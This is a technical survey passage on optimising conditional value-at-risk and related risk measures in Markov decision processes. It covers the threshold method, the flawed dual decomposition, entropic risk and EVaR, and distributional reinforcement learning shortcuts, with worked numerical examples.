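An exact method for static CVaR dates from 2011, when Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, reduced the problem to an ordinary MDP with a larger state. It starts from the form of CVaR that maximises over a target $z$. The planner also maximises over policies, and two maximisations can be done in either order, so

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_z \Big( z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi E\big[(z - X)_+\big]\Big).$$

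For a fixed $z$, the inner problem is to minimise an ordinary average, the expected shortfall below $z$, and dynamic programming can do that. The steps are:

1. Fix a threshold $z$.
2. Add one number to the state, the amount $d$ still needed to reach the threshold. It starts at $z$ and falls by the reward at each step, so it records the reward so far.
3. Work backwards. At the end of the run the shortfall is $W_T(s,d) = \max(d,0)$, and at each earlier step it is $W_t(s,d) = \min_a E\big[W_{t+1}(s', d - r)\big]$.
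4. Compute $z - W_0(s_0,z)/\alpha$, repeat for other thresholds, and keep the policy with the highest result.

For any one policy, the best threshold is its VaR, which is one of the returns the policy can produce. In a finite problem, it is therefore enough to try each possible return, and Zhou's game has six.

When $z = 90$, the player needs −10 after a win, and neither option can fall short. After a loss, the player needs 100. Gambling again then falls short by 110 with probability 0.1, an average shortfall of 11, while the sure option falls short by 105, so the player gambles. At the first step, the gamble leads to a loss with probability 0.1, so its average shortfall is 0.1 × 11 = 1.1. Taking −5 first would leave the player needing 95, with an average shortfall of at least 10.5. The player therefore gambles first, and the score for this threshold is 90 − 1.1/0.1 = 79.

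| Threshold | Best policy for that threshold | Expected shortfall | Score at α = 0.1 | Score at α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | Any | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| −15 | Several, such as −5 twice | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| −10 | −5 twice | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 90 | Gamble; after a loss, gamble again; after a win, either | 1.1 | 79 | 82.7 |
| 95 | Gamble; after a loss, gamble again; after a win, take −5 | 1.6 | 79 | 84.3 |
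| 200 | Gamble twice | 22 | −20 | 53.3 |

At α = 0.15, the method finds the policy that depends on the first result. The policy needs no memory beyond the extra number. This number also removes the time inconsistency, because a planner who keeps the same threshold minimises the same average at every step and so has no reason to depart from the plan.

At α = 0.1, the thresholds 90 and 95 tie. Their policies, gambling twice and banking a win, have the same CVaR but means of 178 and 93.4 respectively. Rigter's rule of choosing the highest mean among policies with the best CVaR matters here, because a program without it could return the policy for 95 and lose almost half the mean without improving the CVaR.

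### What the method costs

The idea of adding a summary of the past to the state predates its use for CVaR. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces it to a 1977 paper on expected utility. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) still uses it to track the accumulated cost.

The main drawback is the size of the new state. The game has only six possible totals, but in other problems the number of possible totals can grow with every step, and with discounting almost every history may leave a different remaining amount. In general the extra number is continuous. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) calls the approach intractable for all but very simple MDPs. That seems too pessimistic for problems with a modest number of states, since a planner can round the extra number to a grid. However, a grid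 of 5,000 values still makes the table 5,000 times larger.

The shortfall is known only when the run ends, so a program that learns by trial and error gets no signal along the way, even if the environment gives a reward at every step. After a long run, the program has little indication of which decision caused the shortfall.

Endless discounted tasks bring a subtler problem. With discount factor $\gamma$, the backward equation becomes

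$$W(s,d) = \gamma \min_a E\Big[W\Big(s', \frac{d - r}{\gamma}\Big)\Big].$$

The zero function satisfies this equation, and Muni and colleagues prove that it is the only bounded function that does. The true shortfall is unbounded because it keeps growing as the threshold rises. Bäuerle and Ott's guarantee holds if the computation starts from a function in a restricted class of functions with the right shape. But a program that bounds its values can settle on a shortfall of zero for every threshold. It would then report the highest threshold it tried as the CVaR, whatever its policy.

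The best threshold and policy also depend on α. A program that solves the inner problem for one threshold at a time has to search again for each α, but a table that covers all starting thresholds, like the one above, can be reused for every α.

### Paying for progress along the way

Muni and colleagues solve the problems of the missing signal and the false solution together by changing when the planner receives the reward. At each step, the planner gets the amount by which that step reduces the shortfall:

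$$\tilde r = \max(d,0) - \max(d - r, 0).$$

With $z = 90$ in the two-gamble game, winning the first gamble cuts the shortfall from 90 to 0 and gives a reward of 90. Losing it raises the shortfall to 100 and gives a reward of $-10$. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the starting shortfall minus the final shortfall. The starting shortfall is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change.

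The new value function is bounded. Repeated updates from any bounded starting point converge to it, because each update shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$. For a grid with spacing $\Delta$, Muni and colleagues prove that the CVaR of the resulting policy is within

$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

of the best possible, provided that rewards are never positive (one can subtract a constant to arrange this) and the planner rounds in the cautious direction. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a spacing of 0.04, for example, the error is at most 3.6 at α = 0.1 but could reach 36 at α = 0.01. Small risk levels need a much finer grid.

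Rounding in the cautious direction also ensures that the program never reports a higher CVaR than its policy has, so there is no evaluation gap. Rounding the other way gives an upper limit on the CVaR any policy could achieve. Running both shows how much CVaR the grid could be losing, even if the true optimum is unknown.

Another version learns from samples. Once the reward is known, the change in the extra number is also known, so one observed step can update the values for every threshold on the grid. Muni and colleagues tested both versions on a grid world where a robot is penalised 1 per move and 10 for entering a crater. They used 5,000 values on the threshold grid, ten random seeds and 10,000 test runs for each policy. At small α, the policies had a better CVaR than the policy that maximises the mean, and they entered fewer craters. The learned policies closely matched the planned ones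 except at α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches from a short, risky corridor to a longer route. The experiments stored values in tables, so they do not show how well the method works with neural networks.

### Keeping the whole distribution

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) keep the same extra number, which they call stock, but store the whole distribution of future returns for each state and stock. A planner can then use one method for many objectives. With discounting, the stored distributions may never converge, because several can tie for the best. For objectives such as the expected shortfall, their scores still approach the best possible, even without a carefully shaped starting function.

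The method can handle an objective only if the objective meets two conditions. If one set of future returns is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must remain so when the starting point is random. Scaling all returns by the discount factor must also not reverse a preference. For endless discounted tasks, the theory adds a smoothness condition, so that a small change in the distribution can change the score only a little. The expected shortfall meets all three conditions, so the method applies to CVaR through a search over the starting stock.

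The error bound in their theorem on CVaR is missing a factor of 1/α. They claim that if a policy's expected shortfall is within ε of the best for every starting stock, searching a grid of stocks with spacing ε gives a CVaR within 4ε of the best. Suppose the choice is between a sure 0 and a 1% chance of −10. The expected shortfalls differ by at most 0.1 for any threshold, so the risky option meets the theorem's condition with ε = 0.1, and its CVaR should be within 0.4 of the best. But at α = 0.01 its CVaR is −10, while the sure option's is 0. The method can still get arbitrarily close to the best CVaR, but the shortfall has to be accurate to αε, so the computation gets harder as α falls, as it does with Muni and colleagues' grid.

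The same paper tests a neural-network version on small grid worlds and on the Atari game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could reach various requested scores when the experimenters changed its starting stock. This shows that a network can learn to use the stock in a game with image inputs. But reaching a requested score is a different task from improving rare, bad outcomes, so the Pong result is weaker evidence about CVaR.

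### Mixtures of CVaRs

The weighted averages of CVaRs that Majumdar and Pavone's axioms allow are also known as spectral risk measures. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, optimise them with a neural network. Each risk level has its own threshold, so optimising these measures directly would mean searching over a whole function instead of one number. To avoid this search, Moghimi and Ku alternate between finding the best policy for fixed thresholds and computing new thresholds from that policy's return distribution.

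Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never falls from one round to the next if the program solves each round fully. The alternation can still get stuck at a policy that is not the best, as Zhou's game at α = 0.1 shows. If the program starts from a threshold of −10, the best policy for that threshold is to take −5 twice. That policy has a VaR of −10, so the threshold never changes and the CVaR stays at −10. If it starts from a threshold of 0, the program chooses the gamble, the new threshold is 90, and the CVaR reaches 79. For plain CVaR, a search over all thresholds rules out this failure. Moghimi and Ku reject the equivalent search for mixtures because it would take too much computation, so it seems wise to run their method from several starting points.

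Their results are mixed. In a simulation of trading an option, each of the policies trained for α = 0.2, 0.6 and 1 had the highest CVaR at the level it was trained for, and the more cautious policies exercised the option earlier. In a second trading task, their method scored 0.27 at α = 0.5, compared with 0.14 for a method that applies CVaR afresh at every step. At α = 0.2, their method did worse, scoring −0.21 compared with −0.17.

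An exact objective does not guarantee that a network trained on it will reach the optimum. The oddest result comes from a simulated lunar lander in wind, where training for CVaR at α = 0.2 gave a worse CVaR at that level (−13.5) than training for an equal mixture of that CVaR and the mean (−2.9). The mixture also gave a higher mean. The standard deviations across training runs were about 15 and 21, respectively, so the difference could be chance. But Moghimi and Ku plausibly suggest that learning only from bad episodes discards useful information from good ones.

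### Entropic risk and EVaR

The entropic risk measure needs no extra number, because the reward so far factors out of the exponential. If the player has already collected $y$ and $X$ is still to come, then

$$E\big[e^{-\beta(y+X)}\big] = e^{-\beta y}\,E\big[e^{-\beta X}\big].$$

The factor $e^{-\beta y}$ is the same for every action, so past rewards cannot affect the choice. Without discounting, the planner can apply the measure step by step,

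$$V_t(s) = \max_a \mathrm{ERM}_\beta\big[r_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big],$$

and the result is exactly the entropic risk of the whole run. Static and nested risk are then the same thing. *RASR* (2022) cites a theorem that this is the only measure with that property among convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, a class that also includes CVaR and EVaR.

In Zhou's game, the planner gambles twice if β is below about 0.46 and takes −5 twice if β is higher. The result of the first gamble never affects the second choice.

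Discounting makes the optimal policy for entropic risk depend on time. Scaling a return by $\gamma$ has the same effect on its entropic risk as lowering the risk aversion $\beta$ to $\gamma\beta$, apart from a constant factor. The planner therefore has to use $\beta\gamma^t$ at step $t$, and becomes less cautious during the run. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, drop the discount and consider tasks that are certain to end eventually. They show that a policy that depends only on the current state is then optimal for both entropic risk and EVaR, and that standard methods such as value iteration and linear programming can find it.

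EVaR becomes tractable in the same way as CVaR. Its definition takes the best β for each policy, and the planner can swap the order of the two maximisations:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup_{\beta>0}\Big(\max_\pi \mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X] + \frac{\log\alpha}{\beta}\Big).$$

The planner solves an entropic problem on the original state for each β, then searches over β. According to Hau and colleagues, the shortcut of planning over changing risk levels fails for EVaR, as it does for CVaR.

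At α = 0.1, the best β in Zhou's game is about 0.03. The planner gambles twice, and the EVaR is about 38, below that policy's static CVaR of 79. EVaR never overstates a policy's CVaR, but optimising it may not find the policy with the best CVaR.

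## Why planning over risk levels can return the wrong policy

The threshold method tracks a running total whose range differs from problem to problem, while the dual decomposition tracks a changing risk level that always lies between 0 and 1. Many researchers adopted the decomposition for this reason after 2015. In 2023, Hau and colleagues showed that the decomposition can report a CVaR that no policy achieves and return a suboptimal policy.

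### How the risk level changes during a run

The method starts from the reweighting form of CVaR. At each step, the imagined opponent multiplies the probability of each next state $s'$ by a factor $\xi(s')$. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler proved that the CVaR of a fixed policy then splits into the CVaRs of what follows:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}[X \mid s'].$$

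Each factor lies between 0 and 1/α, and the new probabilities must sum to one. When the system moves to $s'$, the risk level changes from α to $\alpha\xi(s')$.

This new level has a simple meaning. It is the share of the runs through $s'$ that belong to the worst α share of all runs. An example from Hau and colleagues shows how it works. A run begins in an easy state or a hard state, each with probability 0.5. The easy state pays 200. In the hard state, the planner has three options:

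- a big gamble, which pays −600 with probability 0.25 and 600 with probability 0.75
- a small gamble, which pays −100 or 400 with equal probability
- a safe option, which pays 0.

If α = 0.5 and a policy always chooses the small gamble, the worst half of runs consists of the quarter that return −100 and another quarter that return 200. This includes half of the runs through each state, so the risk level stays at 0.5 in both. If the policy chooses the safe option instead, the worst half consists of all the runs through the hard state, so the risk level rises to 1 in that state and falls to 0 in the easy one. The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the states, always equals the old level.

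### Planning with the risk level

Chow and colleagues turned this formula for a fixed policy into a method for finding a policy. They added the risk level $y$ to the state and let the planner choose the best action for every combination of the two. Written for rewards, their equation is

$$V(s,y) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s', y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big].$$

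To follow the resulting policy, the planner starts at risk level $y = \alpha$ and takes the action stored for the current state and level. It then observes the next state, multiplies $y$ by the factor the opponent chose for that state, and repeats.

People liked planning over risk levels for several reasons. The same grid of risk levels suits any problem, whatever the unit of reward. Chow and colleagues needed only 21 grid points for a map with 3,312 positions, whereas Muni and colleagues used 5,000 values for their threshold. One computation also seemed to give the best policy for every α and every starting state. Finally, there was a theorem that the error shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer.

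Chow and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle crossing a map with 80 obstacles, where each move had a 5% chance of going to a random neighbouring cell. They ran each policy 400 times, shifting obstacles at random to imitate errors in the map. The risk-neutral policy, which minimised the average cost, failed in more than 120 runs. The policy for α = 0.11 failed in 5, and the cost of its successful runs was only about 4% higher. The experiment compared only these two policies, so it could not show whether another policy had a better CVaR at α = 0.11.

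### The faulty step

To find the best CVaR, one has to fix a policy first and then let the opponent choose the worst reweighting for it. The equation above does this in the opposite order. At each step, the opponent chooses the reweighting, and the planner then picks the best continuation for the risk level that results. In general,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi}\;(\cdots)\;\le\;\min_{\xi}\max_{\pi}\;(\cdots),$$

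because whoever chooses last has an advantage. The two sides are equal if there is a saddle point, a policy and a reweighting such that neither the planner nor the opponent gains by changing theirs. Chow and colleagues treated them as equal. At one point their proof takes a continuation that is optimal for one new risk level and uses it as if it were optimal for every level the opponent might choose.

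The example shows what goes wrong at α = 0.5. The opponent first chooses how much probability $w$ to give the hard state. With these numbers, the risk level in the hard state also equals $w$. The table gives the value of each option at the three choices of $w$ that matter.

| Option in the hard state | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big gamble | 0 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
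| Safe option | 150 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Small gamble | 125 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Highest value | 150 | 100 | 300 | |

For instance, when $w$ = 0.25, only the worst quarter of the big gamble's outcomes count, and these are all −600. The value is 0.25 × (−600) + 0.75 × 200 = 0.

A policy has to choose one row. The last column gives the true CVaR of each option, and the small gamble is best, at 50. The dual decomposition instead takes the highest value in each of the other columns and then the lowest of these, which gives a CVaR of 100, although no policy can do better than 50.

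The policy it returns is worse still. At $w$ = 0.5 the big gamble and the safe option tie, so the program returns one of those two. With the safe option, the worst half of runs all return 0. With the big gamble, the worst half is made up of one eighth of all runs at −600 and three eighths at 200, and

$$\frac{0.125 \times (-600) + 0.375 \times 200}{0.5} = 0.$$

So the method reports 100, its policy delivers 0, and 50 was available.

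This method never selects the small gamble at any α, because in the hard state the safe option is better at every risk level below 0.5 and the big gamble is better at every level from 0.5 up. Yet the small gamble is the best choice for every α between 0.375 and 0.6875.

The threshold method finds it. With a threshold of 200, the average shortfall in the hard state is 200 for the big gamble (0.25 × 800), 200 for the safe option and 150 for the small gamble (0.5 × 300). The easy state has no shortfall. The method therefore picks the small gamble, with a score of 200 − (0.5 × 150)/0.5 = 50.

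Unlike a player in rock-paper-scissors, the planner can't close the gap by randomising, because the opponent can also reweight the outcomes of the planner's coin toss. For example, a policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between the big gamble and the safe option still has a CVaR of 0. Hau and colleagues use a general form of this fact to show that they only need to check policies that don't randomise.

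### Why a finer grid does not help

The theorem about finer grids is the part most likely to mislead practitioners, who would naturally add grid points when a result looks suspicious. Adding points only brings the computed value closer to the solution of an incorrect equation.

Suppose the grid for the hard state contains only the risk levels 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Interpolating between them as Chow and colleagues do gives a reported CVaR of 150. Adding the level 0.5 lowers this to 100. The program has then solved the equation exactly, so adding more levels changes nothing. If the program instead tracks the running total used by Ávila Pires and colleagues, a finer grid can bring the policy's CVaR as close to the best as one likes.

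A coarse grid also adds error in the same direction as the faulty step. Chow and colleagues call their interpolated value a conservative estimate. But they work with costs, and their theorem places the estimate at or below the lowest cost they believed any policy could achieve, which makes it optimistic for someone who wants to know how bad things could get.

### How large the error can be

In the example, the reported value is too high for every α between 0.25 and 0.75.

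| α | Reported CVaR | Big gamble | Safe option | Small gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −200 | 0 | −100 |
| 0.3 | 33 | −133 | 0 | −50 |
| 0.4 | 75 | −50 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 117 | 33 | 33 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 129 | 100 | 57 | 93 |
| 0.75 | 133 | 133 | 67 | 100 |

Throughout this range, the opponent's best move is to bring the risk level in the hard state to exactly 0.5, where the big gamble and the safe option tie. This happens because the opponent does best at the point where the planner's reply switches from one option to the other. A rounding error or the order of the actions in the code may therefore determine which option the program returns. At α = 0.3, the returned policy's CVaR is either 0, the best possible, or −133.

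Hau and colleagues also show that the loss has no upper limit. If the big gamble wins or loses a larger amount $M$ instead of 600, the reported value at α = 0.5 stays at 100 and the tie remains, but the gamble's CVaR becomes 150 − M/4. With M = 3,000, the program can return a policy with a CVaR of −600 while reporting 100. If the tie goes to the safe option, the loss is only 50, though scaling up all the rewards still increases it proportionally.

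The error can also occur at the small risk levels used in safety work, even though the table shows none at α = 0.25. If the hard state has a probability of only 0.01, the reported value is too high for every α between 0.005 and 0.995. At α = 0.02, the method reports 150, but its policy delivers 100, and the small gamble would have given 125. This example is closer to a real high-stakes problem, because the dangerous situation is rare and the planner cares about the worst 2% of runs.

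The method is sometimes right, which probably helped the error persist. In the two-gamble game of Zhou and colleagues, it reports the correct values, 79 at α = 0.1 and 84.3 at α = 0.15, and its policies achieve them. The reported value can also be wrong while the policy is right. In the main counterexample by Hau and colleagues, the easy state gives a reward of 10, and the hard state offers a sure 0 or a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. At α = 0.5 the method reports 4, but the best possible CVaR is 0. The method again rates the two options equally, so it may choose the sure 0, which is the best policy, or the gamble, which has a CVaR of −14.

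### Why the reported value is never too low

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025, revised April 2026) explains where the error comes from. For policies whose action depends on the state and the current risk level, the paper defines the evaluation gap as the difference between the value the dual decomposition gives a policy and that policy's true CVaR. In the example, the gap at α = 0.5 is 100.

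The gap is provably never negative. The factors that the opponent chooses at each step multiply to a single factor for the whole run. This product is always a reweighting that the definition of CVaR allows, so the opponent can't push the value below the true CVaR. But it may be unable to produce some of the allowed reweightings, and then the lowest value it can reach may be too high.

This error is in the wrong direction for safety work because it can only make a policy look safer than it is. A method that sometimes understated the CVaR would make people too cautious or lead them to look for a better policy.

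To find out when the gap disappears, Godbout and Durand start from the worst-case reweighting of whole runs and ask whether one can assign a risk level to every point of every run so that three conditions hold:

- The level starts at α, and at the end of each run it equals α times the factor that the reweighting gives to that run.
- At every step, the possible next levels, weighted by their probabilities, average to the current level.
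- At every step, the policy's rule for the current state and level gives the action that the run contains.

The gap is zero exactly when some worst-case reweighting allows such an assignment.

In the example, suppose the program's rule for the hard state is to take the safe option at levels up to 0.5 and the big gamble at higher levels. Starting from α = 0.5, the level in the hard state is 0.5, so the policy takes the safe option. Its worst half of runs are all the runs through the hard state, so the true worst case doubles their probability, and the first two conditions require a level of 1 there. But the rule takes the big gamble at level 1, which violates the third condition. The calculation assumes that an opponent who put all the probability on the hard state would face the big gamble, with its mean of 300, although the policy never switches to that gamble. The calculation therefore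 stops at $w$ = 0.5 and returns 100.

Some rules that depend on the risk level have no gap. For the same example, Godbout and Durand give a rule that takes the small gamble at levels of 0.5 and above and the safe option below. The dual decomposition values this rule at 50, its true CVaR and the best possible. The dual form can therefore represent the right policy and score it correctly, but the search still selects another policy with an inflated score of 100. Any search that keeps the highest score will tend to select policies that its scoring method overrates.

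### No single policy for every α

Planning over risk levels was appealing partly because a user could compute one table of actions and use it for any starting risk level, such as α = 0.05 or α = 0.3. Godbout and Durand prove that this is impossible in general, whichever algorithm computes the table.

In the same example, the best choice in the hard state is the safe option at α = 0.25, the small gamble at α = 0.5 and the big gamble at α = 0.75. In all three cases, exactly half of the runs through the hard state belong to the tail, so the risk level there is 0.5. A table with one action for each state and risk level would therefore need three different actions in the same cell.

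They conclude that practitioners should train a separate policy for each risk level they care about, and say the threshold method has the same restriction. This understates what the threshold method can do. In the example, the best thresholds for the three values of α are 0, 200 and 600, so the amount still needed in the hard state is different for each α, and the table can hold a different action for each amount.

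### Evaluating a fixed policy

Pflug and Pichler's formula is still correct for a fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues give a short proof. The opponent's reweighting of complete outcomes consists of the total probability given to each next state and how that probability is spread over the outcomes within the state. Once the totals are set, the problems within the states are independent, and each is an ordinary CVaR at the new risk level. The proof doesn't need to swap the order of the planner's and the opponent's choices, because the planner has no choices to make when the policy is fixed.

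The policy may depend on the state or on the whole history, as long as its actions don't depend on the opponent's hypothetical choices. Godbout and Durand's third condition then holds automatically. A policy from the dual decomposition can therefore be written as a rule from histories to actions and evaluated correctly. In the example, this would give a CVaR of 0 instead of 100, but it wouldn't show that 50 was possible.

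The formula is correct for evaluating policies and fails only when it is used to choose between them. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why the mistake went unnoticed for so long.

### The entropic version

The corresponding formula for EVaR fails even for a fixed policy. A 2022 paper by Ni and Lai proposed a decomposition of the same form, in which the risk level again changes from α to $\alpha\xi(s')$. Hau and colleagues refute it with an example that contains no decisions. Two equally likely states have rewards of 1 and 0, and α = 0.75. The proposed formula gives 1/3, which is the CVaR, while the true EVaR is about 0.14.

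The problem comes from the rule for updating the risk level. EVaR limits the opponent's relative entropy but doesn't cap each probability separately. The update rule adds the cap from CVaR, because a risk level can't exceed 1 and the new level $\alpha\xi(s')$ is therefore possible only if the factor $\xi(s')$ is at most $1/\alpha$. In the example, this cap stops the opponent from giving the state with reward 0 a probability above 2/3, whereas the entropy limit alone would allow about 0.86.

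Hau and colleagues derive a correct formula. The opponent chooses the new probabilities $q_s$ and the new risk levels $y_s$ separately, and pays for both from one budget:

$$\sum_s q_s\Big(\log\frac{q_s}{p_s} - \log y_s\Big) \le -\log\alpha.$$

This evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but it still takes a minimum over the opponent's choices, so using it to search for a policy reintroduces the faulty swap. Searching over β instead avoids the problem.

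### Why value at risk escapes

A similar decomposition does find the best policy for VaR. The VaR of a policy is at least $z$ if its return falls short of $z$ with probability at most α. One can think of α as an allowance for failure, which the planner divides among the possible states. If state $s$ gets an allowance of $y_s$, the best VaR is

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup_{y}\,\min_s\,\max_a\,\mathrm{VaR}_{y_s}[X \mid s,a], \qquad \sum_s p_s\,y_s \le \alpha.$$

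Here the planner, not an opponent, chooses the risk levels. It also chooses the policy, so both choices are maximisations and can be made in either order. The minimum over states doesn't change this, because the planner can choose the best action in each state separately. Hau and colleagues extend the proof to runs of any fixed length.

In the example at α = 0.2, the planner can give the hard state an allowance of 0.25, which uses up 0.125 of the total. The big gamble falls short of 200 with exactly that probability, so the planner takes it and gets a VaR of 200. The safe option would give 0 and the small gamble −100. The planner has correctly maximised VaR, but VaR is a worse objective than CVaR. The big gamble has a CVaR of −300, and a planner that maximised CVaR would have taken the safe option.

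CVaR at level α is the average of VaR over all risk levels from 0 to α. The exact VaR method can find the best VaR at each level, but averaging these values can overestimate the best CVaR, because different levels may require different policies. In the example at α = 0.5, the best VaR is 0 at levels below 0.125 and 200 at higher ones. The average over levels from 0 to 0.5 is 150, while the true best CVaR is 50 and the dual decomposition gives 100.

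*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) uses the connection more cautiously, keeping CVaR as the objective and adding a VaR term so that the program learns more from each sampled run. In its experiments, this succeeded in some cases where other methods failed to learn a risk-averse policy, or even a reasonable one. It is still unknown whether the VaR part converges from an arbitrary starting point.

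### Which work is affected

According to Hau and colleagues, several later papers rely on the refuted result. Chapman and colleagues (2019), Ding and Feinberg (2022) and Jin and colleagues (2019) used it unchanged, though Chapman and colleagues had hinted that the two sides of the equation might differ. Stanko and Macek (2019) built a faster version of the algorithm, and Rigter and colleagues (2021) extended it without proof to planning with an uncertain model.

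The consequences differ between these papers. Where the main result was a proof of optimality, that result no longer holds. The paper by Jin and colleagues is about planning the motion of an automated vehicle among cars driven by people. Some of the manoeuvres it found may still be good, but nobody can rely on the claim that they have the best CVaR, or on the CVaR that the program reports for them.

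Hau and colleagues mention no accident or financial loss that resulted from the error. Such harm would be difficult to trace, because a policy with an overstated CVaR does badly in rare runs, and people expect a few bad runs from any policy. To notice the problem, someone would have to compare the average of the worst runs with the CVaR the program calculated.

Methods that track the reward so far are unaffected, because they use the form of CVaR that maximises over a threshold.

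### The case for keeping the dual form

Godbout and Durand want to keep the dual decomposition, mainly for the reason it became popular. Risk levels always lie between 0 and 1, so the same standard grid works for every problem, whereas a running total has no natural bounds. They hope future work will produce an exact version for one chosen risk level at a time.

If the rewards and the length of the run are bounded, the return is too, so the argument about bounds is weaker than it sounds. Ni and Lai, in their 2026 work on false human feedback, use the threshold method for CVaR and search only thresholds between −B and B, where B is the largest absolute value the return can take. The grid has to suit the units of the problem and may need many more than 21 points. This is a real drawback, but the threshold method has a guarantee that the dual method lacks.

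An exact dual method would also require solving two problems that Godbout and Durand leave open. Nobody knows whether every policy can be written in terms of risk levels in some way that leaves no evaluation gap. And at present, the only general way to detect a gap is to compute the policy's true CVaR separately, which the method was meant to avoid.

They suggest a possible way round this, which is to take the lowest value calculated for any of the many rules that produce the same behaviour from a given α. The calculated value is never below the true CVaR, so the lowest one is correct if the calculation is exact for at least one rule. In the example at α = 0.5, the calculated value is 100 for the rule that takes the safe option up to level 0.5 and the big gamble above it. The rule that always takes the safe option produces the same behaviour, and its calculated value is 0, the true CVaR.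 It isn't yet clear how to search through such rules efficiently in a large problem.

The existing algorithm still gives a valid upper bound on the best possible CVaR, which is useful for judging policies from other methods. If a policy's CVaR is close to the bound, there is little left to gain. But the bound can be loose. In the example, it stays at 100 no matter how fine the grid is, while the upper bound from Muni and colleagues' threshold planner gets closer to the true value of 50 with every refinement.

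## Choosing actions from a learned distribution of returns

The threshold method and the dual decomposition both add a number to the state, which a popular approach for neural networks avoids. The program learns the whole distribution of returns for each action (distributional reinforcement learning) and, in every state, takes the action whose distribution has the best CVaR. This needs only a small change to existing code, but the policy can be far from optimal even if the program learns every distribution perfectly.

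### Learning quantiles

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, represent each distribution by $N$ quantiles, which are its VaRs at the levels

$$\tau_i = \frac{2i-1}{2N}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,N,$$

so that each quantile stands for an equal share of the runs. With 20 quantiles, the levels are 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975. For route A from the delivery example, the lowest quantile should be −400 and the other nineteen 100. An earlier method, C51, fixed a list of possible returns and learned their probabilities, so its users had to know the range of returns in advance.

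The program learns from one observed step at a time:

1. It observes the reward $r$ and the next state, and picks an action there.
2. It takes one of the estimated quantiles $z$ for that next action and forms a target, $y = r + \gamma z$.
3. It compares the target with each estimate $\theta_i$ for the current action and adjusts the estimate:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,\big(\tau_i - \mathbf{1}_{\{y < \theta_i\}}\big).$$

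Here η is the step size. An estimate moves down by $\eta(1-\tau_i)$ if the target is below it and up by $\eta\tau_i$ otherwise. At level $\tau_i = 0.025$, a step down is 39 times as large as a step up, so the estimate settles where about one target in forty falls below it.

Dabney and colleagues give the correct formula for the loss but swap its two weights when they describe it in words. Code written from that description would learn the 0.975 quantile instead of the 0.025 quantile, and its "CVaR" would average the best runs instead of the worst.

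They prove that, for a fixed policy, exact updates of this kind converge, with the error shrinking by a factor of γ each round. Their program still chose the action with the highest mean return.

### The shortcut

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network that takes any level as input and returns the quantile at that level. To estimate the CVaR, the program draws levels at random between 0 and α and averages the quantiles the network returns. A program with a fixed list of $N$ quantiles averages the lowest $\alpha N$ of them. For route A at α = 0.1 with 20 quantiles, these are −400 and 100, and their average is the correct CVaR, −150.

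The program then picks

$$a = \arg\max_a \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[Z(s,a)\big],$$

where $Z(s,a)$ is the return still to come after action $a$ in state $s$. It uses the same rule for the next action in step 1 above. The 2018 paper left open whether this procedure converges to anything in particular. The practice continues all the same, and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the CVaR of each action's future costs in this way.

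The shortcut ignores what the run has already gained or lost. Adding the reward so far to each action's distribution wouldn't help, because it shifts every action's CVaR by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The choice should depend on how the runs through this state compare with the runs that went elsewhere. The threshold method accounts for this through the amount still needed, but the shortcut has no equivalent and applies the original α again in every state.

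The shortcut also differs from nested CVaR, in which the planner passes back a single number from each state, the CVaR of what follows. The shortcut passes back the whole distribution and uses CVaR only to choose actions. If it has learned the distributions well, its estimate for the starting state is therefore the true CVaR of the policy it follows. Its error is in which policy it chooses, and it doesn't have the built-in evaluation gap of the dual decomposition.

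### Optimal for neither objective

Lim and Malik (2022) proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that the shortcut is not guaranteed to find the best policy for either static or nested CVaR. Their proof uses small problems with adjustable probabilities. The versions below use α = 0.1.

In one problem, a run pays 1 immediately with probability 0.8. Otherwise it reaches a second state, where the planner chooses between a sure 0.01 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. The worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so the shortcut takes the sure 0.01. The whole run then returns 0.01 in a fifth of cases, and its static CVaR is 0.01. If the planner always gambles, the run returns 0 in only 4% of cases, and its CVaR is

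$$\frac{0.04 \times 0 + 0.06 \times 1}{0.1} = 0.6.$$

The better policy takes the same action whenever it reaches the second state, so the shortcut can fail even when the best policy depends only on the current state.

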